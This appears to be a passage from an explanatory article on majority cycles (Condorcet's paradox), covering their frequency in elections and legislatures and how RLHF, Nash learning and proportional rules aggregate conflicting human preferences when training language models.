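| United States | 538 | 70,794 | 2 (0.4%) |
| Australia | 328 | 48,475 | 0 |
| Scotland | 1,070 | 5,125 | 14 (1.3%) |
| Online polls | 22,309 | 33, in polls with a winner | 5,884 (26%) |

The American total includes 28 elections for officers of the American Psychological Association. The other 510 were for public office, and both exceptions were among them.

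One was the 2021 Minneapolis council election discussed earlier. Arab beat Gordon by 4,324 to 4,098, Gordon beat Worlobah by 3,708 to 3,635, and Worlobah beat Arab by 4,056 to 4,037 (McCune and McCune, 2021, *The Curious Case of the 2021 Minneapolis Ward 2 City Council Election*). It was the only election without a Condorcet winner in the database that Graham-Squire and McCune (2023) compiled for *An Examination of Ranked Choice Voting in the United States, 2004-2022*.

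The Minneapolis cycle may be a product of the ballot, which let voters rank only three of the five candidates. Worlobah led Arab by 19 votes, while 822 voters ranked Gordon but neither Worlobah nor Arab. McCune (2023) notes in *Ranked Choice Bedlam in a 2022 Oakland School Director Election* that complete rankings might have removed the cycle.

That explanation does not work for the 2022 school board election in Oakland's District 4, where voters could rank all three official candidates. Manigo beat Hutchinson by 11,370 to 11,322, Resnick beat Manigo by 12,352 to 11,753, and Hutchinson beat Resnick by 12,421 to 12,165. Many voters still left candidates off, including 3,740 who ranked only Resnick and so expressed no preference in the contest that Manigo won by 48 votes. (Todd and Volić calculate slightly different margins for both elections but find the same cycles.)

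### Small polls, ties and selective reporting

The online polls come from the Condorcet Internet Voting Service, a free website that people use for all kinds of group decisions. More than a quarter of the polls had no Condorcet winner, but that figure includes both cycles and ties, which Todd and Volić do not separate. Ties are common in small groups. If ten people each choose between two options at random, they split evenly 25% of the time; with 100 people this falls to 8%, and with 10,000 to 0.8%.

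Andrew Myers, who runs the service, analyzed 10,354 non-political polls and found that those with more votes were less likely to lack a Condorcet winner. About 17% of polls with at least ten votes had none, compared with 2.1% of those with at least 100 votes and 1.2% of those with at least 300. Writers sometimes quote these figures as rates of cycles, but unless ties are excluded, the figures may include polls that had no winner because of a tie. Either way, the steep fall is what one would expect if most of these polls lacked a winner by chance because they had few voters. The polls also offer many options, an average of nine among those with a winner, which gives more opportunities for both ties and cycles.

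A 2014 review by the political scientist Adrian Van Deemen gives a higher estimate, often cited as 25 cycles in 265 elections, or 9.4%. This is close to the 8.8% from the impartial culture model, but probably by coincidence. The review pools studies of very different groups, large and small, and many of the studies examined only a few elections. The 9.4% probably overstates how common cycles are, because researchers who find a cycle are more likely to have a publishable result than those who find an ordinary winner. Van Deemen concluded that the practical importance of the paradox was still unsettled. Earlier, *Condorcet's Paradox* (Gehrlein 2006) surveyed the evidence and concluded that cycles did not seem widespread but had clearly occurred in some real elections.

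Large collections such as Todd and Volić's are less open to this bias because they include elections whether or not anything unusual happened. But incomplete ballots leave out some preferences, and voters may rank insincerely. Survey respondents are asked for their sincere opinions, but surveys miss small parties, and researchers have to guess the ranking when someone gives two parties the same rating. Both methods put the rate for large electorates at around 1% or less, which is reassuring because they have different faults.

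### The dispute over legislatures

William Riker looked for his evidence in parliaments, and the findings above do not settle what happens there. In *Liberalism against Populism* (1982), he argued that cycles had shaped important decisions in American history. He concluded that the outcome of a majority vote has no clear meaning, because an observer cannot tell whether it reflects what the majority wanted or how someone arranged the votes.

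One of his main cases was the Wilmot Proviso. In August 1846, during the war with Mexico, President Polk asked Congress for two million dollars to negotiate a peace. David Wilmot, a Democrat from Pennsylvania, proposed an amendment banning slavery in any territory gained from Mexico. The House adopted the amendment and passed the amended bill, but the Senate adjourned without voting on it.

The House could choose the money with the ban, the money without it, or no bill. Riker assigned a ranking of these options to each party and regional group in the House and inferred a cycle from the rankings. A majority preferred the money with the ban to the money alone, a majority preferred the money alone to no bill, and a majority preferred no bill to the money with the ban.

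The recorded votes do not show this cycle. If members voted sincerely, the amended bill was the Condorcet winner, because it beat the original when the House adopted the amendment and beat having no bill when the House passed it. Riker's reading is therefore right only if some members voted for a bill they liked less than no bill. They may have done so, for instance to embarrass the president or to satisfy voters at home, but evidence of this has to come from outside the roll call.

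In *Democracy Defended* (2003), Gerry Mackie reconstructed the preferences in Riker's cases from the historical record and rejected the cycles Riker claimed, including the one in the Wilmot case. He argued more broadly that almost all published examples of cycles in politics depend on doubtful guesses about what people wanted. The Wilmot case supports him at least in that the simplest reading of the votes has no cycle.

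This difficulty is general, because demonstrating a cycle among three options takes three majority votes, and a bill with one amendment usually gets only two, one on the amendment and one on the surviving version. If members vote sincerely, those two votes can rule out a cycle, as when the same version wins both, but they cannot establish one. For example, if the House adopts an amendment and then rejects the amended bill, there is a cycle if a majority would have preferred the original bill to no bill, but the House never votes on that. A later vote on the original bill may supply the missing comparison, though by then members may have changed their minds or lost their seats.

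Roll calls also record votes, which can differ from preferences. A member may vote for an amendment because they sincerely want it, or because they oppose the bill and hope the amendment will make it unacceptable to others. Speeches, letters and votes on related questions can help distinguish these motives, but historians may interpret this evidence differently, as Riker and Mackie did.

Cycles may be more common in legislatures than in general elections, even if Riker's examples fail. Members of a disciplined party vote together, so a parliament of several hundred people can behave like a group of three or four voters. If three parties of equal size have the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB, the result is Condorcet's original profile, which produces a cycle however large the parties are. Politicians can also write new proposals to split an existing majority, whereas voters in an election choose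 from a fixed list. The low rates in national surveys and ranked ballots therefore count against Riker's general conclusion about popular majorities, but they are weak evidence of how often parliaments have cycles.

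## Many people's preferences in AI training

Companies that train chatbots also have to combine many people's preferences, but these are preferences between responses rather than candidates. A large language model, the kind of AI system behind a chatbot, can answer the same question in many ways, and people disagree about which answer is best. Training turns their conflicting judgements into one way of behaving, without a formal vote.

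### From votes to scores

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a common way to train language models on people's preferences. Annotators read two responses to the same prompt and choose the one they prefer. Developers use these choices to train a reward model, which gives each response a single score. They then adjust the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely, with a penalty for moving too far from its original behaviour.

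Reward models usually rely on the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry described in 1952. If $r(y)$ is the score of response $y$, the chance that an annotator prefers $y$ to $y'$ is

$$P(y \succ y')=\frac{e^{r(y)}}{e^{r(y)}+e^{r(y')}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(y)-r(y'))}}.$$

Two responses with equal scores are equally likely to be chosen, and a response that scores 1 point higher than the other has a 73% chance of being chosen. Training adjusts the scores to make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible.

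No set of scores can reproduce a majority cycle, because if A scores higher than B and B scores higher than C, A must score higher than C. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, state this as a rule that the differences between scores around any loop add up to zero. Suppose that Condorcet's 60 voters are annotators who compare every pair of three responses equally often. To match their votes exactly, A would have to score 0.20 higher than B, B 0.85 higher than C, and C 0.34 higher than A. These differences add up to about 1.4 rather than zero.

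The best fit is therefore a compromise, with scores of about 0.20 for B, −0.04 for A and −0.16 for C.

| Comparison | Annotators' choices | Prediction from the scores |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 55% | 44% |
| B over C | 70% | 59% |
| C over A | 58% | 47% |

The fit takes the same 11 percentage points off each majority, which removes the cycle but reverses two of the three results. Any ranking here has to contradict at least one majority, and Kemeny's order (B, C, A) contradicts only one.

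The order B, A, C matches the Borda order because of how the scores are fitted. At the best fit, each response's average predicted share of the vote equals its average actual share, which for B is 57.5%. Raising a response's score raises all of its predicted shares, so responses with larger average shares must have higher scores. The average share is the Borda count on a different scale. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) prove this in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* and trace the underlying equation to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 work on tournaments. The result assumes that the reward model can give each response any score and is trained on enough comparisons of every pair.

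RLHF can therefore go against a majority even when there is no cycle. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which three people rank three colours blue, red, green and two rank them red, green, blue. A majority puts blue first, but red wins the Borda count by 7 points to 6, so RLHF gives red the higher score. If green is removed, blue wins. As in the dispute between Borda and Condorcet, there is a case for the Borda winner, since nobody ranks red last. Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda count as favouring broad acceptability, and note the standard complaint that it rewards bland responses over distinctive ones.

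The choice of candidates is a bigger problem here than in an election, because language models often produce the same answer in different words. If the pool contained five near-identical versions of B, along with A and C, the 60 annotators' choices would give A the highest score, because A beats every version of B by 33 to 27 and these extra wins outweigh its loss to C.

Some developers keep only the majority's choice for each pair before fitting the scores. As Halpern and colleagues explain, this turns the method into Copeland's rule, so A, B and C would receive the same score.

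The last stage of RLHF can turn a small lead into a large one. In the ideal case, the trained model produces each response with a probability proportional to

$$\pi_{\text{base}}(y)\,e^{\beta r(y)},$$

where $\pi_{\text{base}}$ is the original model and a larger $\beta$ means a weaker penalty for moving away from it. If the original model is equally likely to produce A, B and C, then with $\beta=1$ the trained model produces B 40% of the time. With $\beta=10$ it produces B 90% of the time, although A beats B in a direct vote.

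### Training towards a lottery

Rémi Munos and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced Nash learning from human feedback, which trains a model to predict which of two responses people will prefer instead of giving each response a score. These predictions can form a cycle. The method then treats training as a game between two players. Each player chooses a mix of responses, and its payoff is the chance that people prefer its response to the other player's. The solution is a mix that no other mix beats more than half the time.

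Developers usually add a penalty for moving away from the original model, as in RLHF. Without it, the solution is a maximal lottery, a rule that Germain Kreweras proposed in 1965 and Peter Fishburn later developed. For the 60 annotators, the lottery chooses A with probability 60%, B with 25% and C with 15%. Its chance of winning against each single response is

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{against A: }&0.60(0.50)+0.25(0.45)+0.15(0.583)=0.50\\
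\text{against B: }&0.60(0.55)+0.25(0.50)+0.15(0.30)=0.50\\
\text{against C: }&0.60(0.417)+0.25(0.70)+0.15(0.50)=0.50.
\end{aligned}$$

Since it ties with every single response, it also ties with every mix of them.

The lottery gives the highest probability to A, which Kemeny's rule, ranked pairs and the Schulze method all put last. In a cycle of three, each option's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two, so B's large win over C helps A. If the eight annotators who rank the responses C, B, A moved B up to first place, B's margin over C would grow from 24 to 40, and B's probability would fall from 25% to 18%. In *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) list maximal lotteries among the rules that violate monotonicity, the condition that moving an option up must not reduce its chances.

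Randomizing has two advantages. It treats options alike when the votes give no reason to favor one, so each option in the three-voter cycle has a one-in-three chance. Adding exact copies of a response also does not change the total probability of choosing that answer, although Halpern and colleagues warn that near-copies can change it.

They also bound how much value a method can lose because annotators state only which response they prefer, not by how much. They assume that each annotator values responses on a scale from 0 to 1 and chooses the better one more reliably when the difference is larger. A parameter $\eta$ measures this reliability. For large $\eta$, the best response can be worth at most about $\eta/2$ times as much, on average, as the maximal lottery. No method that uses one anonymous comparison from each annotator can guarantee a smaller ratio, and for RLHF without a penalty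 the ratio can reach at least about $\eta$. This worst-case guarantee does not mean that the lottery does better on typical data.

The lottery also does not remove the disagreement, since a majority of the annotators would still prefer another response to the one the user sees.

### Does the lottery protect minorities?

Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, present mixed outcomes as a way to preserve minority preferences. They contrast these outcomes with RLHF, which tends towards a single response as the penalty for departing from the original model shrinks. But they prove that, if there are no ties, the solution of Nash learning is a single response exactly when there is a Condorcet winner. If 51% of people prefer one of two responses and 49% prefer the other, the maximal lottery always chooses the first,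 and the minority's response is never chosen, just as under RLHF.

So the lottery gives minorities a share only when the majorities conflict, and that share need not match the minorities' size. Kim and colleagues propose a rule that aims for proportionality. It gives each response a probability in proportion to its worst result in any head-to-head vote. For the 60 annotators, the worst results are 25 votes for A, 27 for B and 18 for C.

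| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of first choices | 38.3% | 31.7% | 30.0% |
| RLHF without a penalty | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Maximal lottery | 60.0% | 25.0% | 15.0% |
| Kim and colleagues' rule | 35.7% | 38.6% | 25.7% |

The rule uses the worst result because everyone whose favourite is A votes for A in all of its contests, so A's share of first choices can't exceed its worst result. Pairwise votes don't determine the exact share. If half of one group ranks the options ABC and half CBA, and half of another group ranks them ACB and half BCA, every pair ties in both groups, but C is the favourite of half the first group and of nobody in the second.

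This missing information matters a great deal when there are many responses. Kim and colleagues show that, with 100 responses, no method based on pairwise votes can guarantee each group more than a fiftieth of its proportional share. They also prove that no method can both be proportional, even in a weak sense, and always choose the Condorcet winner when there is one.

In a test using 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films, people preferred RLHF's choices to randomly picked films 78% of the time and Nash learning's choices 77% of the time, but both methods gave some people's favourites no chance of being chosen. The proportional rule gave every film at least 49% of its proportional share, but people preferred its choices to random ones only 60% of the time. That trade-off may be acceptable when people differ in taste. It is harder to defend for questions with a correct answer, because a proportional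 rule would sometimes give a popular wrong answer.

### How often annotators' preferences form a cycle

Liu and colleagues prove that, barring ties, some set of scores agrees with every majority if and only if there is no cycle. (Such scores may exist without RLHF finding them, as the example with the colours shows.) They then argue that cycles are almost unavoidable. Under impartial culture, with at least three annotators and $n$ responses, the probability of a cycle is at least

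$$1-c_1e^{-c_2n},$$

where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are positive constants. It therefore approaches one as responses multiply.

They extend this to the Luce model, in which some responses are more popular than others. Each response has a weight, and an annotator builds a ranking by drawing from the remaining responses one at a time, with probability proportional to weight. The result still holds if the weights stay within fixed limits, but the constants then depend on those limits and on the number of annotators.

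Differences in popularity prevent chance cycles in a large panel, as they do in a large electorate, so if the weights all differ, a large enough panel will almost certainly rank any fixed set of responses by weight. The cycles in the theorem arise because the number of responses grows while the panel stays the same size, so they do not show that a whole population's preferences form a cycle.

Data from small panels give some idea of how realistic the random rankings are. In *TASTE*, Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) recruited two panels of five professional designers to judge AI-generated graphic designs. For each of nine criteria, such as typography or colour harmony, a panel compared the outputs of four image models on 80 prompts. Each designer's rankings were consistent, but the majority preferences formed a cycle on 6% to 15% of prompts, depending on the criterion, compared with the 21%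 expected from random rankings.

Cycles were significantly less frequent than random rankings would produce on only four of the nine criteria taken individually. Across all nine, they occurred on 84 of the 720 prompts, compared with about 152 expected by chance. Zhu and colleagues also drew panels of five from older data and found cycles in 6% of cases for photo-style images, 11% for types of sushi and 15% for films. Random rankings overstate how often cycles occur, but cycles are still fairly common in groups of this size.

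Zhu and colleagues conclude that the designers share a weak common ranking and do not belong to factions with different tastes. The low cycle rates are not evidence against factions, because if a panel had two factions, each with its own ranking, the larger would win every vote and there would be no cycles.

Many of the cycles could also be due to which designers happened to be on the panel. Each designer can agree with at most two of the three majorities in a cycle, so five designers can give those majorities at most ten votes in total. At least two of the majorities must then be 3 to 2, and one designer changing their mind could reverse either of them. In the national election surveys, which had much larger samples, only 0.06% of sets of three options formed a cycle. In TASTE the share must be between 3% and 6%, since any four designs contain four sets of three, and at most two of these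 can be cycles.

Even if few sets of three responses form a cycle, a cycle somewhere can be likely when there are many responses. A hundred responses contain 161,700 sets of three, so if the rate in TASTE carried over, a panel of five would almost certainly have at least one cycle. So Liu and colleagues are probably right about small panels, even though their model exaggerates the disagreement. It matters more for training whether one response beats all the others, since a cycle among poor responses does no harm if a better one is available. Under Liu and colleagues' model, such a winner also becomes unlikely as the number of responses grows, but TASTE has too few responses per prompt to test that.

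Experiments with reward models give indirect evidence of majority cycles. Dong and colleagues varied how finely a model could distinguish between jokes, types of sushi or chatbot responses. Finer distinctions preserved more information about people's preferences but also exposed more conflicts that no single score could fit, and the total error was often lowest at an intermediate level. Not all of these conflicts are cycles, because a single score also fails when the majorities form no cycle but their sizes do not fit one scale.

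*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds a term for cyclic preferences to the usual difference between scores. With the small language model Gemma-2B-it, this improved results on a benchmark for reward models by 1.23%. Some of this modest gain may come simply from having a more flexible model.

### Cycles in a single model's choices

Developers sometimes replace human annotators with language models, but this does not necessarily avoid the problem. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, asked seven open-weight models to compare pairs of items from four sets of 50: jokes, people in moral dilemmas about a runaway car, US cities by population, and isotopes by half-life. They repeated each comparison with different wordings and with the items in both orders.

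If a model applied a single ranking with some noise, then whenever it usually preferred A to B and B to C, it would prefer A to C at least as often as it made either of those choices. In nearly all cases, the models broke this pattern too often for a single noisy ranking to explain. Some of the violations were cycles. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B, for example, chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

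Chawla and colleagues then tried a mixture of up to five rankings, in which each choice follows one ranking picked at random. The mixture usually predicted new comparisons at least as well as a single ranking, and it improved most on moral dilemmas and half-lives. They suggest that language models contain several consistent points of view, absorbed from many authors and annotators, and that combining these produces cycles, as voting does.

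Their human data fit this idea well. In the moral dilemmas, 59% of the weight went to a ranking that protects children and pregnant women, and 26% to one that protects doctors and executives at their expense. The explanation is less certain for the models, which were also inconsistent about facts. In two of the rankings inferred for DeepSeek-R1 14B, Denver is the third-largest city on the list, while in the main ranking it is 41st, which looks like confusion rather than a difference in values. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that noise shared between comparisons could look like a mixture, and that they have no independent evidence that the separate rankings exist inside the models.

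### Whether Arrow's theorem applies

In its ideal form, RLHF violates the same condition of Arrow's theorem as the Borda count does, independence of irrelevant alternatives. AI training might also avoid the theorem in other ways.

Real preferences might be restricted enough to rule out cycles. Researchers often assume that responses have measurable features, such as helpfulness and politeness, and that each person gives each feature a fixed weight. With a single feature, everyone ranks the responses in the same order or its reverse, so cycles are impossible. But two features are enough to allow all of Condorcet's rankings.

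Reward models can fail in other ways even under this restriction. Luise Ge and colleagues showed in 2024 that a model which scores responses by a weighted sum of features can rank one response above another even when everyone prefers the second. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, prove that more flexible formulas, including some small neural networks, can make the same mistake. It happens because the same few parameters determine every score, so training may get a small unanimous difference wrong to fit larger or more frequent ones. This problem is unrelated to Arrow's theorem. Hollender and Kraiczy show that comparisons spread evenly over all combinations of features can prevent the mistake under idealized conditions, but the scores may still contradict a consistent majority ranking.

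Taking into account how strongly people hold their preferences offers another way out, but single pairwise choices mostly reveal little about this. An even split can mean that nobody cares much or that two camps feel strongly. Halpern and colleagues describe results in which two comparisons from each annotator, or a choice of the best of three responses, reveal far more about the range of preferences, if those preferences have a suitable structure. Developers would still have to decide how to compare one person's strength of feeling with another's, as Sen's 1970 theorem requires.

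Randomized outputs avoid Arrow's theorem most directly. Maura-Rivero and colleagues cite a proof that maximal lotteries are the only rule that satisfies versions of Arrow's conditions adapted to lotteries. However, this rule does not produce a single ranking. The lottery for the 60 annotators selects A over B, B over C and C over A when only two responses are available at a time, which is the original cycle.

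Unlike an elected government, a chatbot can give different people different answers. Halpern and colleagues describe systems that learn a separate reward for each user or present several views side by side, and they warn that personalization can reinforce what people already believe. A collective ranking is unnecessary where each user can have the response they prefer, but it is still needed for rules that apply to everyone, such as which requests a chatbot should refuse.
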